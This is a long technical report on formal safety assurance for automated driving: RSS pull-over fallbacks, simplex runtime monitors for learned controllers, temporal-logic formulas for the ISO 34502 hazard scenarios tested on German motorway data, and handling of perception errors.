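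Even the weaker guarantee formally assumes that other vehicles stay above the legal minimum speed, so the theorem does not cover a vehicle that stops in its lane, although the distance rule alone can handle that case. The decision module also checks whether the other vehicles' acceleration is exactly zero. Real measurements fluctuate, so a practical system would need a tolerance, and the pull-over proof would have to account for it.

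### Simulations with Mazda's planner

Eberhart and colleagues used a research prototype from Mazda as the advanced controller. Like the planner tested for avoidable collisions, it scores many short paths and takes the best one. The team simulated the pull-over scenario with different stopping points, starting positions and speeds, and varied whether and when other vehicles braked.

No collisions occurred in the simulations, and the subject vehicle reached its stopping point in every setting where the other vehicles did not brake. The paper does not report the number of simulations. Since the theorem already rules out collisions under its assumptions, these results mainly show that the software worked as intended.

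Two runs in which another vehicle braked are more informative, because the theorem does not guarantee arrival in that case. Both began with the subject vehicle in Lane 1 at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s. In Lane 2, car 1 was almost alongside and car 2 was at 30 metres. Car 3 was at 90 metres in Lane 1.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point | 180 m | 120 m |
| Car 2 brakes at 3 m/s² | from 1 s to 1.5 s | from 1.5 s to 3.5 s |
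| Speed that car 2 loses | 1.5 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Final manoeuvre | merge in front of car 1 | merge behind car 1 |
| Stopping point reached | yes | yes |

The planner drove at the start of the first run, but the pull-over rule soon took over and accelerated the subject vehicle to merge in front of car 1. When car 2 then braked, the distance rule took control and slowed the subject vehicle in Lane 1. Once car 2 had finished braking, the pull-over rule resumed and completed its original plan, which was still safe. The description of this run first puts the end of the braking at 1.5 seconds and later at 3.5.

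The second run began similarly, but when the pull-over rule resumed, merging in front was no longer safe, so it switched to braking and merging behind car 1. Eberhart and colleagues attribute the change of plan to the longer braking. However, the stopping point was also 60 metres closer, which left less road for merging in front, so the two runs do not isolate the effect of the braking.

Hasuo's 2023 slides compare three versions of the planner: one without a fallback, one with the plain distance rule and one with the pull-over rule. In the scenario where the distance rule kept the car safe but away from the shoulder, the planner without a fallback cut in dangerously. The pull-over version merged behind the other vehicle and reached its goal. In another scenario all three versions arrived safely, but the pull-over version was the quickest because it accelerated and merged in front. A proved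 rule can therefore make a car less cautious where the proof shows there is enough room.

Mazda's planner samples paths and is not a learned component, so these simulations provide no direct evidence about neural networks. Hasuo lists machine learning among the controllers the fallback can protect. That claim rests on the black-box argument, which applies to a neural network as long as the network cannot interfere with the decision module or the baseline controller.

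### Fallbacks for learned controllers

Other researchers have put fallbacks around learned controllers. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a system is checked while it operates and corrected before it breaks a safety condition. According to the review in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), the Neural Simplex Architecture combines a neural network with a verified baseline controller, and a distributed version covers groups of machines that each run their own safeguard.

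Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested the design on physical machines in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). They ran the neural network and the safety software in two isolated parts of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack in the network's part would not disable the fallback. This isolation provides the independence assumed in the black-box argument.

One of their machines was a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. The monitor used a calculated region from which the simple controller can restore balance. When a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability, the simple controller took over, restored the balance, and returned control to the network. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4.

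The other was a small rover with a laser scanner. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered it along a corridor, and the safety software lowered its speed limit as it approached an obstacle:

| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Outer | limit the speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Middle | limit the speed to 1 m/s |
| Inner | stop until a person permits the rover to continue |

When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the speed limits kept it under control and it reached the end of the corridor.

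Nesti and colleagues set the rover's zones by experiment, because its wheels slipped on the smooth floor. They also made the side zones smaller than the braking tests suggested, since larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. The rover is therefore good evidence that a fallback can react quickly to a learned controller's mistakes, but it has no proof like the one for the pull-over rule. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, noting that calibrating a threshold through tests does not make it a formal guarantee.

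Companies now use related designs on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the paths a generative model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer is AI-based, so it is not a simple, proved decision module. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

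The Mercedes-Benz CLA also runs a learned end-to-end driving system in parallel with a classical safety system, according to Nvidia's Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. Kani supports the design with certificates and safety ratings, but these do not prove that the switch between the systems always happens in time.

### When the monitor or the fallback can be wrong

Some recent methods use learning in the decision module as well. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), a neural network estimates whether the driving policy will remain safe, and a gate activates corrections when the estimate is unfavourable. In a recorded traffic scenario left out of the training data, the original policy braked but hit a vehicle to the side. With corrections, the car avoided the collision, and the original policy resumed at 9.9 seconds.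 Removing either of the first two corrections led to a crash. The method can correct a manoeuvre that a fixed rule may not cover, but a wrong estimate could leave the corrections off when the car needs them.

A fallback can also be used without a proof that it is safe. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a fallback for a learned policy that merges onto a highway. If the policy proposes an action that violates the safety condition, the system chooses the available action with the lowest predicted risk of getting too close to another vehicle. Engineers can add this fallback without retraining the policy. But the least risky action may still be unsafe, whereas an RSS rule starts its response only from states in which that response is known to work.

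Even a proved filter depends on the conditions it was designed for. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor can misjudge safety outside the operational design domain. Damage to the vehicle can cause the same problem. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that the original simplex architecture handles software failures well, but a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so that the fallback no longer suits it. If a car's brakes have lost half their power, a fallback that assumes full power will start braking too late.

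Most runtime assurance for driving also concentrates on avoiding immediate harm, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Its framework checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, including passing its checkpoints and staying within its remaining budget. The pull-over rule addresses the same concern for a single manoeuvre, with a proof.

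Extending that proof to a complete journey would take many more rules. Hasuo distinguishes between buses and taxis on fixed routes, which must handle everything along a known road, and private cars, which may drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as on highways. In both cases, engineers need to know in advance which traffic scenarios the car will meet to derive a rule for each.

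## Writing ISO 34502's dangerous traffic scenarios in temporal logic

Deriving a rule for every traffic scenario requires a list of the scenarios. Japan's carmakers had drawn up such a list for testing, and it became the basis of ISO 34502, an international standard for evaluating the safety of automated driving systems. The standard describes its scenarios in English, which can be ambiguous and which testing software cannot process directly. In 2024, Hasuo's team and two co-authors from Mitsubishi Electric translated 24 of the scenarios into signal temporal logic (STL). Mitsubishi Electric had proposed the standard as a case study, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *Mathematical Formulation of ISO 34502 Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

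### From a carmakers' framework to an international standard

ISO 34502 grew out of a framework by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). Employees of Toyota, Honda and Nissan headed the responsible committee, as the membership list in Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) shows. The framework starts from a United Nations principle that automated vehicles must not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The latest edition, Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), divides events accordingly:

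| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | the system must avoid an accident | the system should reduce the harm |
| Not foreseeable | developers should collect the event and learn from it | insurance and other social measures apply |

Only events that are both foreseeable and preventable count in the evaluation.

Japan's economy ministry, METI, funded supporting research and describes the resulting procedure in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022). Developers set a safety target, such as surpassing a competent driver, and choose test ranges for quantities such as the speed of other vehicles. They use these to derive critical scenarios, test the system in those scenarios and compare the results with the target. If the system falls short, they revise it and start again.

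The standard sorts the causes of danger by which of the three stages of driving they affect, to avoid gaps in the list. Perception disturbances, such as light reflections, affect the sensors. Traffic disturbances come from road shape and other road users' behaviour, and affect planning. Vehicle control disturbances, such as strong wind or an uneven load, affect how the car carries out a manoeuvre. The 2024 formulas cover traffic disturbances from ordinary vehicles on highways.

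### Twenty-four combinations

Each of these traffic disturbances combines a road sector, something the subject vehicle does and something the other vehicle does. Three road sectors, two behaviours of the subject vehicle and four of the other vehicle give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios, which the standard numbers as follows:

| Road sector | Subject vehicle | Other vehicle cuts in | cuts out | accelerates | decelerates |
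|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main roadway | keeps lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Main roadway | changes lane | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Merge zone | keeps lane | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Merge zone | changes lane | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Departure zone | keeps lane | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Departure zone | changes lane | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

Most of these scenarios involve two vehicles. Scenario 2 involves three, because the danger comes from a slow vehicle that the subject vehicle encounters only after the car between them leaves the lane.

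A programmer who has to find every "dangerous cut-in" in a thousand hours of recordings must first settle questions that the English phrase leaves open. How small must the gap be, and does the answer depend on speed? Does the cut-in begin when the other vehicle starts to drift sideways, when it touches the line, or when it is fully in the lane? Does a vehicle that squeezes in just behind the subject vehicle count? Two programmers could answer differently and report different numbers from the same recordings. The National Institute of Informatics gives "forcible lane change" as another phrase that people interpret in different ways, and says that engineers working from English have to write new software for each scenario.

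### One template for all scenarios

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses a single template, whose parts follow the structure of the standard:

```
scenario = safe at first
           and road sector
           and initial condition
           and behaviour of the subject vehicle
           and behaviour of the other vehicle
```

The table shows how two of the scenarios fill in this template.

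| Part | Scenario 1, cut-in | Scenario 4, deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at first | no danger for a minimum time | the same |
| Road sector | both vehicles on the main roadway | the same |
| Initial condition | none | other vehicle ahead, in the same or an adjacent lane |
| Subject vehicle | keeps its lane until danger arises | the same |
| Other vehicle | cuts in | is slower and keeps to the lane until danger arises |

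STL has an "until" operator, written U. p U q is true if q becomes true at some moment and p holds at every moment before that. For merge and departure zones, only the road sector changes, so eight sets of behaviours cover all 24 scenarios.

The cut-in itself has the formula

not same lane ∧ ◇(danger ∧ ◇[0,m] (same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead))

The diamond means "at some moment", and m is the minimum duration of a danger. At the start, the two vehicles are in different lanes. Later there is a moment of danger, and at that moment or within the next m seconds, the other vehicle is in the subject vehicle's lane and ahead of it. A vehicle counts as being in a lane if any part of it is in that lane.

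STL cannot store a value for later use, so a formula cannot refer to "the lane in which the subject vehicle started". The software has to supply that lane as an input. For future work, the team suggests extending STL with a way to freeze values.

### Danger as a broken RSS distance

All 24 formulas share one definition of danger. Two vehicles are in danger when they stay closer than the RSS distance, both along the road and sideways, for m seconds. The rule for following another car uses only the distance along the road, which would be far too strict in traffic with several lanes because every car beside the subject vehicle would count as a danger.

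The sideways distance follows the same idea as the distance along the road. Each vehicle might steer towards the other during the response time and then correct its course at a comfortable rate. If v₁ and v₂ are the sideways speeds of the left and right vehicles, with movement to the right counted as positive, the formula is

max(0, (v₁ − v₂)ρ + aρ² + ((v₁ + aρ)² + (v₂ − aρ)²)/(2b))

With the team's values of 0.6 seconds for ρ and 1.5 m/s² for both a and b, two cars that drive straight ahead need 1.1 metres between them. If one moves towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 2.6 metres.

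In an example of a cut-in, the subject vehicle drives at 100 km/h and another car drives at 90 km/h in the next lane. At these speeds, the RSS distance along the road is 57 metres. The lanes are 3.75 metres wide, and both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the middle of their lanes. After two seconds, the other car begins to move over at 1 m/s.

| Time | Gap along the road | Sideways gap | Sideways gap needed | Danger | Same lane |
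|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 27 m | 1.95 m | 1.1 m | no | no |
| 2 s | 24 m | 1.95 m | 2.6 m | yes | no |
| 3 s | 22 m | 0.95 m | 2.6 m | yes | yes |

The gap along the road is too short from the beginning, but there is no danger while the cars are far enough apart sideways. Danger begins when the other car starts to move over. The car crosses the line a second later, while the danger continues, so the formula for scenario 1 is true.

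Earlier work often measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. By that measure, two cars travelling five metres apart at the same speed are in no danger. The RSS distance accounts for the possibility that the front car suddenly brakes. It also leaves little to adjust, because apart from the RSS parameters, the formulas need only the minimum durations of danger and of initial safety, whereas a definition that relies on "hard braking" needs a threshold for how hard. The choice of RSS parameters still matters a great deal.

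### Why every scenario must begin safely

The team's early formulas did not require the situation to be safe at the start, and many matched recordings for the wrong reason. A formula of the form p U q is true immediately if q is true at the first moment, whatever p is. If two cars are already too close when a recording begins, "the other vehicle is slower until danger arises" is true even if the car ahead is accelerating away, because there is no earlier moment at which it would have to be slower.

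The added condition requires the vehicles to keep the RSS distance in at least one direction throughout a short initial period, which was 0.6 seconds in the experiments. The behaviour in the formula then has to occur before the danger. The condition also excludes real dangers that arose before the recording began, since the data don't show how they arose.

### A test on German motorways

The team tested the formulas on highD, an existing dataset of vehicle movements recorded by drones above German motorways. Considering only cars, they found 99,656 pairs that were in danger at some point and kept the 32,398 in which danger followed a period of safety. Most of the others were excluded because a drone records only a short stretch of road, and the cars were often already too close when they came into view.

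They evaluated seven scenarios, numbers 1 and 3 to 8, on these recordings and counted how many matched at least one formula. This took about two hours on a laptop.

| Reading of the standard | Matching pairs | Share of 32,398 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 24,038 | 74.2% |
| With a wider meaning of "accelerate" and "decelerate" | 30,288 | 93.5% |
| Also with a wider meaning of "ahead" and "cut in" | 31,139 | 96.1% |

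The literal reading missed a quarter of the cases, mainly because ISO 34502 explains acceleration and deceleration as differences in speed relative to the subject vehicle. Under this reading, a decelerating vehicle must stay slower than the subject vehicle until danger arises. Suppose the subject vehicle drives at 100 km/h, 45 metres behind a car at 110 km/h, which begins to brake gently at 2 m/s². At first the RSS distance is 38 metres. By the time the car ahead has slowed to 100 km/h, the gap has grown to 47 metres but the RSS distance has risen to 48. The danger arises before the car ahead is ever slower than the subject vehicle, so the literal formula does not match. The wider version also counts a vehicle as decelerating if it is braking.

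The other change relaxes the position requirement. In the literal version, a vehicle is ahead only if its rear is beyond the subject vehicle's front. The wider version compares the two vehicles' fronts and counts a cut-in even if the other vehicle enters the lane behind the subject vehicle. This added only 2.6 percentage points to the total but raised the number of cut-ins from 4,091 to 9,364.

The share of matching pairs is the formulas' recall. It shows that the standard's categories, interpreted broadly, cover almost every way in which danger arose on these roads. But the team selected the 32,398 pairs using its own definition of danger, and human experts might not call the same situations dangerous. Precision was bound to be 100 percent, because every formula contains the condition that selected the pairs. The recordings aren't labeled by scenario type, so the team could not calculate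 precision or recall for cut-ins or any other single scenario.

Raising the minimum duration of danger from 0 to 0.6 seconds made little difference. The number of relevant pairs fell to 28,881, and recall rose slightly, to 74.7 percent for the literal version and 96.8 percent for the widest. The team concludes that the formulas are stable with respect to this parameter, though it tried only these two values.

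The formulas are less suitable for sorting dangers into types. In the literal version, scenarios 3 and 4 each matched 21,941 pairs, presumably because one encounter can fit both, since the front car has a faster vehicle approaching from behind while the rear car has a slower one ahead. A slow car that cuts in can also match both the cut-in and the deceleration scenario. The team notes that the standard aims to cover all disturbances, not to classify them.

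Other researchers had searched the same recordings with their own definitions. Schneider and colleagues (2020) tried two measures of danger, while Zlocki and colleagues (2022) first looked for the manoeuvres whether or not they were dangerous.

| Definition | Cut-ins | Decelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider, less than 4 s to collision | 144 | 22 |
| Schneider, less than 2 s behind the car ahead | 7,219 | 112 |
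| Zlocki, no danger required | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| STL, literal | 4,091 | 21,941 |
| STL, widest | 9,364 | 26,008 |

The number of cut-ins varies by a factor of 65, so the English phrase can be interpreted in very different ways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* compares its figure of 9,364 with the 7,219 found by Schneider and colleagues. But Schneider and colleagues counted only vehicles that entered the lane in front, so the literal figure of 4,091 is a fairer comparison. The paper also infers from the similar numbers of decelerations in the last column that braking on a motorway almost always breaks the RSS distance. Similar totals do not prove this, because the two methods may have found different encounters.

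The experiment left 17 of the 24 scenarios untested. The highD data contain no merge or departure zones, which ruled out scenarios 9 to 24, and the software could not handle the three vehicles in scenario 2. The team also left out trucks, because their physical characteristics differ from those of cars and should require different scenario descriptions. Merging can be much more complicated than in these two-vehicle formulas. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies another formal notation to a merging example with five cars and four lanes, taken from an annex of ISO 34502, and could not list all the example's variations.

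### Searching recordings and generating tests

Once a scenario is written as a formula, existing STL software can search driving logs for it, a task called monitoring. In 2024 slides about the JST project, Hasuo compares this with the usual practice, in which finding every dangerous passing manoeuvre in a log took tens of hours of inspection or purpose-built programming. With monitoring, an engineer writes a formula of fewer than ten lines, and the software processes about 100,000 events per second and returns a list of matching time intervals.

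*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) explains why logic suits this task. Many test engineers describe a scenario as a simulation model with ranges for its parameters, such as a starting speed between 80 and 100 km/h. To monitor a log with such a model, software must work out whether the model could have produced the recorded drive, and with which parameters. If the scenario is a formula instead, the software only has to check whether the drive satisfies it. Monitoring during a drive is harder, because the software can give a final verdict only when no possible continuation of the drive could change it. It can report a cut-in once one has happened, but it cannot rule one out until the drive ends.

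Engineers can also use the formulas to generate tests by searching for simulated drives with high robustness, meaning drives that satisfy a formula by a wide margin. The original definition of danger is unsuitable for this. It requires the distance d between the fronts of the two cars to lie between zero and a limit D, so its robustness is the smaller of d and D − d. With a limit of 50 metres, a distance of 25 metres scores 25 and a distance of 5 metres scores only 5, as if the closer car were less dangerous. The team therefore offers a second version with a robustness of 1/d − 1/D. Its scores are 0.02 at 25 metres and 0.18 at 5 metres, so they rise as the cars get closer. The same distances count as dangerous under both versions.

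A drive can match a formula and still be an unfair test, because the formulas describe how danger arises but do not require that a good driver could have prevented a crash. The JAMA framework evaluates only preventable events. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by specifying a response for the vehicle under test as well as the attack. Each clause names the vehicle whose movements it may change. The software first plans the attack against a vehicle that does not react, then plans a response that begins only after the attack has started. Without this order, the vehicle under test could prevent the attack before it started, or the attacker could chase it as it tried to escape.

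### Debugging a formula

People make mistakes when writing formulas, and a wrong formula may look reasonable. To catch these mistakes, the team used its own browser-based tool, STL Debugger. Given a formula and a signal, the tool shows whether the signal satisfies the formula and by how much. It can also generate an example signal that satisfies a given formula. If the user didn't mean to include that example, the formula needs correction.

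This is how the team found a fault in its first, looser definition of danger. The tool produced an example in which the two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other, and the team eventually adopted the RSS distance instead. To check a correction, one can ask the tool for a signal that satisfies the old formula but not the new one, which shows what the change excludes.

Generating example signals for long formulas is difficult, and existing tools struggled with the formulas for ISO 34502. Sato, An and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Hasuo, therefore worked on generating these signals automatically.

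### Whether a formula means what the standard means

The translation fixes the meaning of the formulas, but people must still judge whether the formulas match the standard's English text. The National Institute of Informatics goes further, stating that the translation fixes the meaning of the scenarios. In the motorway test, the literal version follows the standard's own explanation of acceleration and misses a quarter of the dangers. The wider version catches most of them by departing from that explanation, and the team presents it as a proposed extension of the standard.

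One easily overlooked discrepancy is in the cut-in formula, which limits how long after danger arises a car can enter the lane, but not how long before. Suppose a car at 90 km/h moves into the lane 80 metres ahead of a subject vehicle at 100 km/h. The RSS distance is 57 metres, so this is an ordinary lane change. If the subject vehicle does not slow down, the gap falls below that distance about eight seconds later. The formula then classifies the event as a dangerous cut-in, although the danger arose because the subject vehicle failed to slow down.

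Scenario 4 has a different flaw. Its initial condition allows the other vehicle to be in an adjacent lane, but another part of the formula requires that vehicle to be in the subject vehicle's lane from the start, so the words "or an adjacent lane" have no effect. An example signal from a debugger might not reveal this, because every signal would look sensible.

In his JST slides, Hasuo proposes a "lawyer model" for dividing the work. A specialist interviews the people who need a specification, writes and maintains the formula, and illustrates its meaning for them, so that they do not have to learn the logic. They still have to approve the formula, as clients approve a contract. For ISO 34502, the client would be the ISO working group responsible for the standard, whose published edition came out 17 months before the formulas.

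Zeng and colleagues use a large language model to draft an STL specification from a description, and a type checker returns errors for the model to fix. The checker enforces the rules about which vehicle a clause may change and when the vehicle under test may react. It cannot check whether the specification matches the description, so the researchers judged the resulting scenarios independently. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent.

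### The standard since 2022

The first edition of ISO 34502 is still current. ISO (2022) describes it as guidance for limited-access highways. A related standard, ISO 34505, followed in June 2025 and sets out how to evaluate scenarios and extend them into test cases (ISO, 2025).

Version 3 of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) framework added ordinary roads, and version 4, from March 2026, added pedestrians and expanded its coverage of cyclists. JAMA also checks its scenario categories against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan. The 2024 formulas cover none of the additions in versions 3 and 4, and the team listed motorcycles, intersections and vehicle control disturbances as future work.

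So far, the formulas have mainly been used in research. Sato and colleagues began their work because example signals for the formulas were hard to find. In his slides, Hasuo presents the search of driving logs as a collaboration with industry and announces a university start-up for mid-2024.

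## Learned perception, end-to-end driving and industrial use

The proofs and the formulas for ISO 34502 take the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. A real car has to estimate them, usually with neural networks.

### How measurement errors affect the distance rule

At 100 km/h, with the parameters used for ISO 34502, the RSS distance is about 48 metres. Suppose the true gap is 44 metres and the perception system overestimates it by 5 metres. The monitor receives a gap of 49 metres and reports that the subject vehicle is safe. If the car ahead makes an emergency stop, and the subject vehicle speeds up during its response time before braking as the rule prescribes, it hits the car ahead at about 26 km/h. The theorem still holds, because the RSS condition was false from the start.

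Errors in speed can do more harm than the 5-metre error in the gap. If the system estimates the front car's speed at 100 km/h when it is really 93 km/h, it overestimates that car's braking distance by 6.5 metres.

Engineers can add a margin if they know how large the errors can be. If the error is at most 5 metres, the monitor can require a measured gap of 53 metres to ensure a true gap of at least 48. The larger gap reduces road capacity. If cars are 4.5 metres long, one lane carries about 1,740 cars per hour with gaps of 53 metres, compared with 1,900 with gaps of 48. Allowing for the speed error as well raises the gap to 60 metres and lowers the capacity to about 1,550.

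No margin, however large, helps if the system misses a car completely, because the monitor adds the margin only to the distance it requires from vehicles it knows about.

Late detection is easier to deal with. At 100 km/h, the subject vehicle needs up to 96.5 metres to respond and stop behind a stationary car. If it only detects the car at 80 metres, it may hit the car at about 51 km/h. It could avoid this by driving at no more than 89 km/h, but only if it reliably detects every vehicle from at least 80 metres away. A more sensitive detector misses fewer vehicles but also reports more that do not exist, and braking suddenly for one of these can surprise the driver behind.

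### Which errors are dangerous

The project's Waterloo group worked on this problem. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), Czarnecki and Salay treat perception as a form of measurement and use its uncertainty to define safety requirements. With four co-authors, including Intel's Jack Weast, they then extended RSS to uncertain perception in *PURSS* (2020).

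*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains how to test a perception system with PURSS. Testers work out which control actions are permissible given the system's picture of the scene, and which are permissible given a more accurate reference picture. The system is potentially dangerous if its picture permits an action that the reference forbids. The table applies this test to the distance rule at 100 km/h.

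| True gap | Estimated gap | Permitted by the true gap | Permitted by the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 m | 49 m | brake | brake or continue | potential danger |
| 60 m | 65 m | brake or continue | brake or continue | no effect |
| 53 m | 46 m | brake or continue | brake | unnecessary caution |

The first two rows have the same 5-metre error, but it matters only in the first. A test that averaged the errors in metres would count these two equally and give the most weight to the error in the third row, whose only harm is needless braking.

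On the road, the car has no reference to compare its perception with, but it can consider a range of possible situations and take only actions that are safe in all of them. If the true gap could be anything from 44 to 54 metres, it has to brake. Likewise, if the network cannot tell whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the car needs an action that is safe for both.

Salay and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much harm an error could cause, called incurred severity. It is the worst harm that could follow from the car's action, minus the worst harm that could follow if perception were correct. Suppose the planner would brake for a pedestrian but drive over an empty bag. Mistaking a pedestrian for a bag then has high incurred severity, while mistaking a bag for a pedestrian makes the car brake unnecessarily but does not raise the measure. Calculating incurred severity requires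 knowing how the planner reacts to each scene, which is hard to find out for a black box. According to the review, the case study covered only wrong labels for road users. It left errors in position and speed to future work, along with doubt about whether an object exists, which includes the case of an undetected car.

Hasuo mentions a more general method for making rules tolerate perception errors, which works with Event-B, the modelling framework that Kobayashi and colleagues used for the pull-over scenario. He also lists two ways to get more information out of learned perception. One is to use the network's confidence scores, although a network can give a wrong output a high score. The other is to look for disagreement between different kinds of sensor data. If the estimated gap is 49 metres from camera data and 44 from laser data, a monitor can use 44 as the safer estimate.

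### Accepting a small risk

A strict limit on the error is often unrealistic, because a neural network occasionally makes a very large mistake. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a risk threshold to RSS. The threshold limits the probability that the car's safety envelope, the space it keeps free around itself, is smaller than the one it would need if it could observe everything perfectly.

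A simplified example shows the drawback of such a threshold. Suppose the errors in the measured gap are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres, and all other measurements are exact.

| Accepted probability that the gap is too short | Margin | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.7 m | 53.0 m | 1,740 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 m | 54.5 m | 1,700 |
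| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 m | 57.8 m | 1,600 |

Reducing the risk by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the margin. This result depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which makes large errors extremely rare. If the network misjudges the gap by 20 metres once in 10,000 measurements, the last row is false, and engineers would need a great deal of data to detect such rare errors.

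Another approach still plans for the worst case. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes software that calculates how the car and surrounding traffic could move, given uncertainty in the sensors, the models and other drivers' behaviour, and then makes decisions that keep the car within set safety limits. This gives a formal guarantee, but someone still has to supply and justify the limits on sensor errors.

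### A safety case for perception

Engineers present such a justification in a safety case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. In *The Missing Link* (2022), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues propose a template for the part of a safety case that connects the safety of the whole car to requirements on perception. They worked with researchers from DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts. In the template, each perception requirement follows deductively from a claim about the car. They tried it in a detailed case study.

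For the distance rule, such an argument might run as follows:

1. The car does not hit the vehicle ahead if it keeps the RSS distance and the other assumptions of the proof hold.
2. It keeps the RSS distance if the monitor requires 53 metres and perception never overestimates the gap by more than 5 metres.
3. Perception exceeds this limit so rarely that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Engineers can prove the first two steps with the project's methods, but the third needs measurements. To show at 95 percent confidence that fewer than one estimate in a million exceeds the limit, they need about three million independent estimates, none of which exceeds it. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces three million images in 28 hours, but successive images show almost the same scene, so they are far from independent. The test drives also have to include the conditions that make errors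 more likely. In a set of slides, Czarnecki names two such factors, sensor noise and how well the data cover the intended driving conditions.

### Monitoring an end-to-end driving system

In end-to-end driving, one neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. A fallback can still treat this network as a black box. If the network outputs a path, the monitor can calculate the car's position over the next few seconds and check whether it would come too close to another vehicle.

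The monitor also needs data on where the other vehicles are. In a conventional car, a perception stage produces a list of them. An end-to-end network does not have to produce such a list, and if its developers train it to do so, the list may contain the same mistakes that led the network to plan a bad path. The monitor therefore needs its own source of information, and its value depends on how often that source and the network's perception fail at the same time.

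Suppose the driving network fails to detect a vehicle in one in 10,000 encounters. The table shows how often the monitor would miss this failure. The figures in the second column are invented.

| Source of the monitor's information | Monitor misses the same vehicle | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The driving network itself | always | 1 in 10,000 |
| A second network with the same cameras | 1 in 10 of these cases | 1 in 100,000 |
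| A fully independent system | 1 in 1,000 of these cases | 1 in 10 million |

Two networks that use the same cameras tend to fail together in glare or fog. Radar and laser sensors have different weaknesses from cameras, so they provide a better check on a camera-based network. Full independence is still hard to achieve because some conditions, such as heavy snow, affect several kinds of sensor at once. Independent monitors also raise false alarms.

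A monitor can thus have trustworthy inputs in an end-to-end car, but only if engineers build and test a separate perception system, which gives up some of the simplicity that makes end-to-end driving attractive. Among the designs already on the road, Waymo checks the paths from its generative model with a separate AI-based layer, while the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a classical system in parallel. In both, the protection against a missed pedestrian depends on how much the two parts share, and a proof of the rules for switching between them would not show that.

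Waymo began driving in Tokyo in 2025, at first with people at the wheel. In August 2026 it held a press briefing on its technology and the situation in Japan. ケータイ Watch's *「Waymo」の自動運転技術のカギは“検証のループ”、ソフトウェア担当がそのしくみを解説* (2026) describes a "loop of verification" as the key to Waymo's technology. Repeated verification can reveal how often perception fails, but this statistical evidence can't prove that perception will work on the next trip.

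The Japanese company TIER IV develops open-source driving software. It listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 22 July 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Tier IV lists in Tokyo to fund open autonomous driving platform*). Its chief executive, Shinpei Kato, wants 30 percent of the world market in the 2030s for Level 4 software, which drives without a human driver under certain conditions (*Tier IV Eyes 30 Pct Global Share in Level 4 Self-Driving*, 2026). Kato argues that joint work with outside engineers speeds up development. Open code also helps verification, because anyone can study the planner or insert a monitor. It helps less with learned components, because publishing a network's parameters does not explain its decisions.

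### The start-up Imiron

The ERATO project led to two more JST grants while it was still running. The ASPIRE grant funded cooperation with researchers in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to Hasuo's 2024 slides about his JST-funded research. The START grant (JPMJST2213) funded preparations for a company that would use logic to explain the quality of automated driving software.

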